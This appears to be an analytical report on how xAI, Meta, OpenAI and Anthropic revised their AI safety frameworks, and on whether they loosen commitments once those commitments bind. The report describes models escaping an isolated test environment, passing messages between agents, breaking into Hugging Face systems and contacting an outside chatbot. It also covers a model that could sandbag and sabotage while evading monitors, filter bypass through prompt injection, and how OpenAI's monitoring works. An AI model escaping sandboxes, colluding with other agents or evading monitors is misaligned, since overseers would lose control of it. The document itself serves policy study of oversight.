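| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% | 39% |
| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% | 84% |

The draft applied only to models not yet in development. According to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), Grok 4 began training around September 2024 and Grok 4.1 around May 2025, so the draft would have covered only Grok 4.1. That model exceeded all six example caps.

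These results come from a model without safeguards, while xAI seems to have intended the caps to apply to a model with safeguards. Even so, the caps would have been hard to meet. Expert virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, and the best models had reached 35.4% by January 2025. To bring Grok's score below 15%, xAI would have had to make it less useful to legitimate biologists.

xAI dropped the caps in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of 20 August, when Grok 4's results already made clear that its next model would exceed them. In their place it required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That is arguably a better measure, because it concerns what users can get from the model and not what the model knows. The change is still the closest fit to the hypothesis in xAI's record. It would be much stronger evidence if the caps had been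 promises and not examples in a draft.

### The MASK limit

In February, xAI had also suggested, as an example, that Grok should lie less than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In August it kept that figure and made it a condition of deployment.

*A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* explains that MASK tests whether a model will knowingly contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester first gives the model a reason to lie, such as asking it to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. xAI counts a lie when the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts them, so a sincere mistake does not count. The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions.

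The limit was lenient, since a model could lie in almost half of the cases and pass. It was also probably easy to meet. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that instructing models to be honest improved their honesty by about 12%, though they still lied in many cases. xAI treated the limit as a safeguard against loss of control, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks from misaligned models.

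| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) |

The figure for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI released the model about a week after making the limit a condition of deployment. The company defended the release and left the limit in place.

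Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, very close to the 50% limit. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the score can't be distinguished from the limit. xAI had already trained the model to be honest before testing it, so it couldn't get an easy improvement by starting that training. xAI revised the framework on 30 December, six weeks after publishing this score. That was a good opportunity to loosen the limit if it had begun to bind, but xAI kept it.

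xAI removed it on 30 June 2026, when the pressure had eased. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had reported a rate of 27% in April. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the test, although xAI lists Grok 4 at 43% in both cards. It suggests that Grok 4.20 is more honest because it follows instructions better. On the published evidence, Grok was well within the limit when xAI dropped it, so the case does not fit the claim that developers loosen commitments where they bind.

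xAI was not trying to avoid the test either. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* report later models' results on a version called MASK-Rectified.

### What replaced the numbers

xAI removed its limit on restricted biology and chemistry answers in the same revision, and that limit may have been closer to binding. In November 2025, the filter on users' requests missed 3% of direct questions about restricted biology and none about chemistry, within the 5% limit. When testers added prompt injection, text designed to make the filter fail, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. xAI had never specified whether the limit applied under attack, and the model might have refused some of the requests that the filter missed.

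Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company will develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. In some ways this is stricter than the December text. It also covers development, and it removes an exception that allowed a release if the expected benefits outweighed the risks on a particular benchmark. But xAI decides what is acceptable, and outsiders no longer have a number to check its decision against.

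The June text, much of which follows the European code of practice, also added harmful manipulation as a risk domain. This was not very demanding, because Grok 4.20 won only 8% of its games in the codeword test that OpenAI had used to measure persuasion. A promise to maintain a "Security Goal" could be more demanding, since the attackers it must identify include insiders and state-sponsored groups. However, xAI doesn't say how well it must protect the weights against each of them. It also removed its earlier claim that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker.

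In both August and December 2025, xAI planned to add limits on other benchmarks, but it never did. Some of those limits could have been hard to meet. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test of models that act on a user's behalf, compared with 14% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. In another test, 33% of prompt injections succeeded against Grok 4.20, up from 5%.

### Outside testing and unexplained revisions

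In the February draft, xAI promised that both internal and qualified external teams would attack Grok's safeguards to find weaknesses. In the August text, xAI dropped the promise of external testing and said only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications.

xAI does not seem to have dropped the promise to avoid the work, since keeping it would have added little to what the company was already doing, at least by 2026. In August it cited independent assessments of its models' hacking abilities, and in April 2026 it gave outside testers early access to Grok 4.20 to probe which requests it would refuse and look for deceptive or scheming behaviour.

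xAI's own explanation for these changes can't be weighed, because it has never published one. Its four unexplained revisions contain 88 material changes by Zhu's count. In February xAI had promised to make material changes to its benchmarks and limits public, and it may consider that publishing each new text was enough.

### How the changes code

| Revision | Change | Direction | Incremental cost | Binding? |
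|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Mar 2025 | Models that only match the frontier excluded | Loosened | Low | Probably not |
| Meta, Apr 2026 | High models may be released with safeguards | Mixed | Low, or high on the strict reading | Depends on Muse Spark's rating |
| Meta, Apr 2026 | Critical models may be developed with safeguards | Mixed | High if triggered | Probably not |
| Meta, Apr 2026 | More models covered | Strengthened | Low to moderate | Possibly |
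| Meta, Apr 2026 | Harder hacking tests before release | Added | Moderate | Possibly |
| Meta, Apr 2026 | Reports and loss-of-control domain | Added | Low to moderate | No |
| xAI, Aug 2025 | Example caps on dangerous abilities dropped | Loosened | High if adopted | Only if adopted |
| xAI, Aug 2025 | MASK limit made a release condition | Strengthened | Low for Grok 4 | Yes, for Grok Code Fast 1 |
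| xAI, Aug 2025 | External attacks on safeguards no longer promised | Loosened | Low | Probably not |
| xAI, Jun 2026 | MASK limit replaced | Loosened | Low | No |
| xAI, Jun 2026 | Limit on restricted answers replaced | Loosened | Low, or moderate if it covered attacks | Unclear |
| xAI, Jun 2026 | Security Goal | Added | Unknown | Unclear |

The August entry for MASK is odd because Grok Code Fast 1 must have been nearly finished when xAI adopted the limit. On paper, the company imposed a release condition that one of its own models was about to fail. Holding the model back or retraining it would have made this an impressive tightening, but xAI released it anyway, so the limit constrained nothing and xAI gave up nothing by keeping it through the near miss in November. A developer willing to breach a commitment has less reason to loosen it, so counting revisions will make such a developer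 look steadier than one that rewrites a rule before breaking it.

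## Costly tightening at live thresholds in late 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on their most capable models for safety reasons, and both described the delays as costly. OpenAI had a model that might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and Anthropic had decided that it met its AI research threshold. If the cost-asymmetry hypothesis is right, developers loosen commitments once they start to bind, so these delays are the strongest apparent counterexamples to it. How much they count against it depends on whether the companies were tightening their commitments, keeping old ones or acting without any commitment at all.

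### From the Hugging Face breach to Astra

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the models wrote files to an internal service that supplies software packages, using it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They also reached the internet through this service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not plan to release. The service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI began handling the episode as a security incident the next day.

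OpenAI immediately stopped research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a restricted form, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.) OpenAI used the pause to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring.

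On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had no part in the breach. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained on a smaller scale to check its safeguards.

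OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### What the safeguards cost

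OpenAI's new monitoring uses detectors that read the model's internal activity to check every token, or fragment of text, it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning, its actions and their order. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

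OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers (inference is the computing a model uses to produce its output). The increase for a whole training run is smaller, about 10% if inference makes up half of the run's computing. The 20% estimate is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's early classifiers added. Anthropic later reduced that overhead with a first check that uses little computing, but OpenAI's system already has one, so it may have less room for the same reduction.

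The stricter isolation probably cost more, although OpenAI gave no figure. Researchers now have to run untrusted code in stronger sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. OpenAI also rebuilt its network so that one compromised service should not be enough to let a model onto the internet. It wrote that this took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environments.

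The interruptions continued after the release. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, it had allowed only 30 minutes for serious alerts. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent barriers. By November, it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

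### What version 2 already required

Some of these measures were new, but others fulfilled a commitment OpenAI made in April 2025. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework required it to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. The framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

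| Measure | Relevant rule in version 2 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs with code or internet tools stopped in July | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use at High | Probably went further |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | No rule requiring a pause after an incident | Probably went further |
| Astra work paused until secure | Risks sufficiently minimized during development at Critical | Kept its commitment |
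| Largest run held until 28 August | The same, if future versions are also Critical | Probably kept its commitment |
| Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | Development rule applies only at Critical; Sol was High | Went further |
| Safeguards on the released model | Risks sufficiently minimized before release | Kept its commitment |

The two-week pause is hard to classify because OpenAI says only that it came after the Hugging Face incident. If it began in July, it began before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, so the rule for Critical models did not apply.

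The extended monitoring is the clearest case of OpenAI doing more than it had promised. Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and their reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run that used tools. Outside reviewers also found gaps in its monitoring, and by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

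### The framework that has not changed

OpenAI announced these requirements in blog posts. It was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, but does not seem to have produced a new version by early December. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to deployment but does not replace the framework. OpenAI could therefore stop monitoring models at Sol's level without changing version 2 of the framework.

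A developer can tighten its practice by starting to do something safer without tightening its text, which would mean promising to continue. Zhu's method would record none of OpenAI's new measures, because it compares successive versions of a framework and there is still only one version.

The cost formula will also give a misleading result if OpenAI writes the measures into a new version. OpenAI will already be paying for the monitoring and isolation by then, so promising them will add little cost, and a coder will mark the revision as a cheap tightening. That would be correct for the promise but would leave out the large expense OpenAI took on before making it. The coder should therefore record the cost twice, once relative to OpenAI's practice before July 2026 and once relative to its practice just before the revision.

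OpenAI may also have weakened the organisation behind the framework during the same period. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains. In November it brought in four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

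### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. It expected the safeguards on the general release to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In *Safety overview* (2026), it reported monitoring all outside use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost". These restrictions could also reduce its revenue.

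The safeguards did better than earlier ones in OpenAI's tests. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. A model could try to solve each task or attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

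However, Astra is also better at hiding its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI points out that the model was following instructions, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, OpenAI was relying on expensive monitoring that its newest model could sometimes evade.

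Version 2 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so OpenAI could decide that 27 days of further work were enough. A stricter developer might have waited longer. The commitment was binding in the sense used here, because it changed OpenAI's plans for training and release, but OpenAI had a good deal of control over how long it stayed binding.

### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay that the company had postponed training its next model. The delay affects pretraining, the first and longest stage, which Anthropic moved from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had separately held back releases, as shown by passages quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), and some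 reports mistook the training delay for a six-week delay to a release.

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next-generation model | To improve weight security and alignment | At least six weeks, longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard it wanted | Better classifiers |
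| Full internal use of a frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | Not specified |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. It planned to test a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants lawmakers to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's planned wait was less than a quarter as long as the one he proposed for the industry.

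It is unclear how much Anthropic lost from the pretraining delay, because outsiders do not know whether it would have been ready to start in November or how it used its chips in the meantime. If it used them to serve customers or run smaller experiments, it lost less than a developer whose chips stood idle.

Amodei said no specific incident prompted the decision. Nolan reports that rumours had spread that weekend about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic would have good reason to secure the weights of a model with such abilities, whether or not the finding influenced the delay.

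Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering before trading began on 19 November. The announcement came eleven days later, too late to affect the offering price. This timing might suggest that Anthropic waited until it had the money. Investors did not seem to mind the news, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading is a poor measure of what a delay costs, since buyers may have been reacting to the hint of a powerful new model or to a lower risk of an accident. Still, the rise suggests that the delay was less of a commercial sacrifice than it would have appeared a year earlier.

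### Whether Anthropic's policy required the delay

Anthropic probably did not have to delay pretraining under its own policy, although it had determined on 10 November that it met the research threshold. The policy still requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor or strong evidence that its competitors are all careful, and neither condition seems to have been met. Amodei has said that developers are only a few months apart, which is hard to reconcile with a clear lead. Anthropic is also unlikely to have had such evidence about its competitors, because models from several developers had escaped their test environments that summer.

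The pause in releases is closer to a written duty, because Anthropic still promises protections against misuse. But Amodei justified it by the standard Anthropic believes more capable models need, not by a provision of the policy. For now the company's measures are tightened practice, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

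Anthropic had also paused work earlier in the year. After disclosing three incidents in July, it stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### A costly promise that OpenAI kept

OpenAI's conduct is good evidence against the claim that developers loosen commitments when they bind. The company could have avoided the delay by rating Astra High while it gathered more evidence, publishing its rewrite before completing the evaluations, or letting its leadership overrule the safety advisers. Instead, it announced within a day that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and treated the uncertainty as a reason to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic had removed a similar rule on uncertain results six months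 earlier.

OpenAI had strengthened the commitment in 2025 by lowering the Critical threshold, which required little sacrifice at the time. The case is more impressive because OpenAI kept the lower threshold sixteen months later, when it applied to the company's most valuable unreleased model.

Anthropic's dropped requirement for security against states had also started as a distant promise, but the two companies faced waits of different lengths. OpenAI could satisfy itself about Astra in under a month, whereas Anthropic doubted that it could build some of the necessary protections within a year or two. Anthropic put its classifiers and 100 security controls from 2025 in place without a long halt, which fits the same pattern. Perhaps developers keep burdensome commitments that they can meet in weeks and loosen those that might stop them for much longer. This hypothesis is narrower than the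 original, and a handful of cases is not enough to establish it.

### Restraint without a promise

The claim about tightenings holds up better, because neither company added the new restraints to its framework. The hypothesis may describe what developers write but not what they do. A company can have good reasons to slow down without wanting to promise that it will. It can end a voluntary delay when a competitor catches up, the safeguards seem good enough or investors lose patience. But if it has promised to wait for a particular safeguard, it must keep waiting or publicly break its word.

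Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the summer's pauses on these grounds, telling Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Both companies have since asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. OpenAI proposed shared thresholds on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, and said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

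But written commitments and practice are more closely linked than this suggests, since OpenAI slowed Astra's development at least partly because a written rule required it. Anthropic's voluntary delay is a clearer example of practice diverging from written commitments, because the company paused unilaterally in November after giving up its promise to do so in February.

### When inaction costs more

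Incidents and public scrutiny may also have made these delays cheaper than carrying on. Both raise B in the cost formula, the amount a developer would spend even without a commitment. Suppose, with invented figures, that better isolation costs $50 million. A company that would have spent $10 million on it before a breach might willingly spend $45 million afterwards. The extra cost of a promise then falls from $40 million to $5 million, although the isolation still costs $50 million.

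AI developers were under considerable pressure. By 10 August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office noted in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic on the day its shares began trading. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company.

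OpenAI's first stoppage fits this explanation well because it came immediately after the breach. OpenAI says its measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face, and the rules for Astra had a separate trigger. For Anthropic, the public setting matters more than any single incident. Its announcement answered critics, supported its chief executive's proposals for legislation and pleased investors.

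One can explain almost any burdensome safeguard by supposing that going without it would have been worse for the developer, so measures that attract little attention are a better test. When OpenAI's agent contacted an outside chatbot in September, the company's own monitoring found the leak, and there was no outside company like Hugging Face to complain. OpenAI could have fixed the configuration error and resumed work within days, but it kept its most capable models out of training and evaluation until October. However, it also knew by then how bad another breach would look.

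## Other explanations for the pattern

A company that loosens a safety commitment just before it binds may be avoiding the burden of complying. It may also have found a flaw in the rule or be reacting to a competitor. Any of these could lead to the same edit on the same date, so telling them apart requires evidence that we would expect under one explanation but not the others.

### Learning from first use

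Developers wrote most of their thresholds before their models were close to reaching them. A rule's flaws tend to show when a team first has to comply with it, which is also when it starts to cost money. We would therefore expect developers to edit thresholds their models are approaching, whether they are fixing flaws or avoiding costs.

The explanations differ on which direction the changes should go. A team that learns from applying a rule for the first time should find some parts too strict and others too weak, and should be able to show what went wrong. Zhu's count of 230 loosenings against 77 strengthenings is more one-sided than this would suggest, but learning could still explain it if companies promised too much at first and mostly learned to promise less.

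A better test is whether the developer can point to a problem it recorded before changing the rule. Anthropic could do this in October 2024, when it disclosed a late evaluation and missing testing techniques. When it narrowed the definition of an insider in May 2025, it offered an argument about the threat but no finding from its own security work. Its ASL-4 security requirement had never applied to a model, so the company could have learned about it only indirectly, from the effort ASL-3 took.

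OpenAI's pending rewrite should help show whether the company is learning from experience or avoiding commitments that would constrain it. The Hugging Face breach exposed a rule that was too weak, since Version 2 requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. If OpenAI is learning, the new version should extend that rule to less capable models and commit the company to stopping a run when monitoring fails. If the new version describes the monitoring but doesn't require OpenAI to stop the run, avoidance will look more likely.

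### Competitors' releases and revisions

Competition is one reason safety commitments are burdensome, since a six-week delay hurts a developer more when a rival is a month behind. But if competition is the main reason for a loosening, the loosening should follow a rival's release or revision of its commitments. The developer should also tighten again once its rivals have similar safeguards, which a company that only wants to save money has no reason to do.

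Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta removed "Do not release" from its framework six weeks later, but Google DeepMind revised its framework ten days after Meta and strengthened more commitments than it loosened. Two revisions in opposite directions are weak evidence about whether other companies followed Anthropic, and Meta had probably begun drafting its 57 new commitments before Anthropic published version 3.0.

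Three developers now let a rival's conduct affect their own safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively. If companies each accept a risk because a rival's model already poses it, each release raises the level of risk against which the next is judged.

Anthropic's policy also offers a way to check whether competition can lead developers to strengthen safeguards. The company promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at comparable cost. If it does so when a competitor moves ahead, that would support the competition account, although the cost condition excludes the cases that would provide the strongest evidence.

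### Rules that nobody edits

Staff are more likely to revise a rule they work with every day than one that has never applied. This alone could concentrate loosening among binding commitments, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| | Binding | Not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 40 | 80 |
| Edited | 24 | 16 |
| Loosened | 18 | 12 |
| Strengthened | 6 | 4 |

Developers here loosen 45% of their binding commitments and only 15% of the others, which looks like an attempt to avoid constraints. But they also strengthen binding commitments three times as often as the others, and both groups have three loosenings for every strengthening. If developers were avoiding constraints, we would expect that ratio to be higher for binding commitments. Anyone coding these changes should therefore report the ratio as well as the rate of loosening.

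Inattention to rules that no model is close to triggering can't be the whole explanation, because developers do edit such rules. Google DeepMind rewrote its research threshold when its tests showed no sign that a model was close to reaching it.

Developers also influence which commitments appear to bind, since they decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds reached, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A company that avoids these consequences by not declaring a threshold reached never needs to edit its framework, and a coder would record the commitment as not binding. Nine months after removing the most burdensome consequences, Anthropic determined that it had met its research threshold. That fits the argument, but its models had also improved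 a great deal by then. OpenAI's quick announcement about Astra is a clear case of a company declaring a threshold reached despite the burden of doing so.

### Display

Meyer and Rowan (1977) and Brunsson (1989) argued that organisations keep the formal structure they show to outsiders separate from what they do. Zhu applies this idea to developers' changelogs. It implies that companies will publicise additions more than removals. In the revisions that developers explained publicly, their explanations did not identify 23 of 31 removals on Zhu's strict measure, and 6 of 8 moves to another document.

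Zhu compares this with Diane Vaughan's explanation of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan argued that specialisation kept everyone at NASA from seeing how far the organisation as a whole had drifted from its standards. Similar specialisation could leave gaps in a changelog, but it wouldn't explain why loosened commitments are left out more often than strengthened ones. Zhu therefore finds display a better explanation, though the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

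If developers want to hide what they save by loosening commitments, changes that loosen burdensome commitments should be harder to find in changelogs than changes that loosen trivial ones. If they care mainly about appearances, how burdensome a commitment was should make little difference. Developers were more open about changes to the consequences of test results than about changes to governance, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

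The idea that commitments are for display explains less well why developers loosen them near thresholds, because a company that ignores its framework has no need to change it. xAI, for example, released a model that exceeded the company's honesty limit and did not change the limit. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did more than their frameworks required, the opposite of what one would expect from Meyer and Rowan.

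### What the law requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) now govern much of what frameworks contain.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that sign | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
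| Risks | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | CBRN, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control |
| Going ahead | Only if the developer determines that the risks are acceptable | Developer describes how it reviews risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
| Security | Protection against insiders and non-state attackers, with listed measures or equivalents | Developer describes how it protects unreleased weights |
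| Review | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may be inadequate | Every year |
| Revisions | Changelog explaining how and why; unredacted text to the EU's AI Office within five business days | New text and a justification published within 30 days |

The Code sets stricter security requirements than SB 53. Its rules are designed for an attack by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Signatories must encrypt stored weights, limit who can reach them, run background checks and review access at least every six months, unless they use other measures that achieve the same objectives. SB 53 lets developers choose their level of protection, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

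Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Declining to sign does not exempt a company from the AI Act, which became enforceable for these models on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now restrict access to a model or impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

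Neither regime requires a developer to list each commitment it has changed. A developer could satisfy both by writing in a changelog that it made its safeguards "less prescriptive".

### Compulsory tightenings

A tightened commitment is evidence about a developer's choices only if the developer could have chosen otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company that avoids costs has a 10% chance of volunteering a burdensome security promise, while a company that ignores cost has a 40% chance. The promise is then evidence, by four to one, that the company ignores cost. If the law requires the promise, the chances might be 95% and 98%, and the ratio falls to about 1.03. The security may be just as expensive when the law requires it, but the promise is then almost no evidence of the company's attitude to cost.

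Several of the tightenings that seemed to count against the hypothesis match a legal provision closely.

| Tightening | Legal provision | What goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold (Sep 2025) | The Code requires signatories to assess this risk | Adopted almost a year before enforcement |
| Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ (Apr 2026) | The Code covers the same attackers and most of the measures | Dedicated insider-risk teams, threat hunting |
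| Meta's wider coverage of models (Apr 2026) | SB 53 frameworks must cover models above 10^26 operations | Smaller models that are more capable than Meta's earlier ones |
| Meta's reports on new models (Apr 2026) | SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model | Reasons for deployment |
| xAI's Security Goal (Jun 2026) | The Code requires a goal of the same name | Nothing obvious |

This comparison most weakens the example of Security Level 2+, the best candidate for a burdensome tightening at Google DeepMind. But Google made the promise publicly, when it could have left the details to the version it gives the AI Office.

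Legal duty is a weaker explanation for Meta's harder hacking tests, because SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. It can't explain OpenAI's lower Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI adopted in April 2025, before Europe had finished the Code or California had passed SB 53. So these two cases are better evidence of what developers choose.

Future additions on governance will be especially hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that frameworks must describe who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks, most had no risk officer or internal auditor. If companies now add these roles to their frameworks, the Code will be the obvious reason.

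### When legal duty encourages loosening

The law may also give developers a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a company that doesn't pause has broken its own framework only if it promised to pause. The maximum fine is trivial next to the cost of halting a training run, but statements about safety can also create liability under other laws. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face breach, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance law.

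If fear of liability were behind the loosenings, companies would have weakened promises that exceed the legal minimum whether or not a model was near the threshold, and they would have started when the laws were taking shape. Anthropic published version 3.0 eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which fits that timing. But Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since about early 2025, and Anthropic had already put its statutory commitments in a separate compliance framework. Anthropic's loosenings in 2024 came too early for fear of liability to explain them.

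Zhu counted it as a loosening when Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments from the Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance framework. But Anthropic wrote that framework to meet its legal obligations, so the state may be able to enforce a commitment there more easily than the original. Outsiders can't trace how the framework has changed, because Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions. Too few commitments have been moved this way to change the overall count much.

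### Before and after January 2026

SB 53, which requires developers to justify revisions, took effect on 1 January 2026, and Zhu compared revisions made before and after that date. Among revisions with a published account, developers failed to identify 92 of 153 changes (60%) before the law took effect and 160 of 239 (67%) afterwards. Changelogs were no clearer afterwards, though a gap this large would occur by chance about 17% of the time even if every change were independent.

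Zhu makes no causal claim, and the composition of the two groups shows why. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both.

| Developer | Not clearly announced, before → after | Loosened, as % of changed old commitments, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% → 67% | 82% → 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% → 48% | 71% → 38% |

The two companies moved in opposite directions after the same law took effect, and the rest of the comparison is between different companies.

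The date is also a poor dividing line. Europe published its Code in July 2025 and California's governor signed SB 53 that September, so developers could adapt early. European enforcement began only after the last version in Zhu's data. In the meantime, models became more capable and competition intensified. There is also no comparison group of similar developers unaffected by the laws. A better study would compare, within each revision, commitments on subjects the law covers with commitments on subjects it doesn't.

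### Emissions targets and chemical plants

Other industries have longer records of voluntary promises. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (8%) missed their targets, 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them before the outcome was known, and the remaining 633 (61%) met them.

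Companies were more than three times as likely to let a target disappear as to report missing it. Making the promise had also improved their media coverage and environmental ratings, but the researchers found no significant penalty in either when companies failed. This is close to what the display account predicts. But most companies kept their promise when it came due, as OpenAI did with Astra.

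The comparison with AI is loose. An emissions target has a number and a fixed date, whereas an AI developer doesn't know when a model will reach a threshold and judges for itself whether one has. Some companies may have met their emissions targets because they chose easy ones or because the pandemic cut their emissions in 2020. To tell whether companies were avoiding costs, one would also need to know how much each would have had to spend to meet its target, and the outcomes don't show that.

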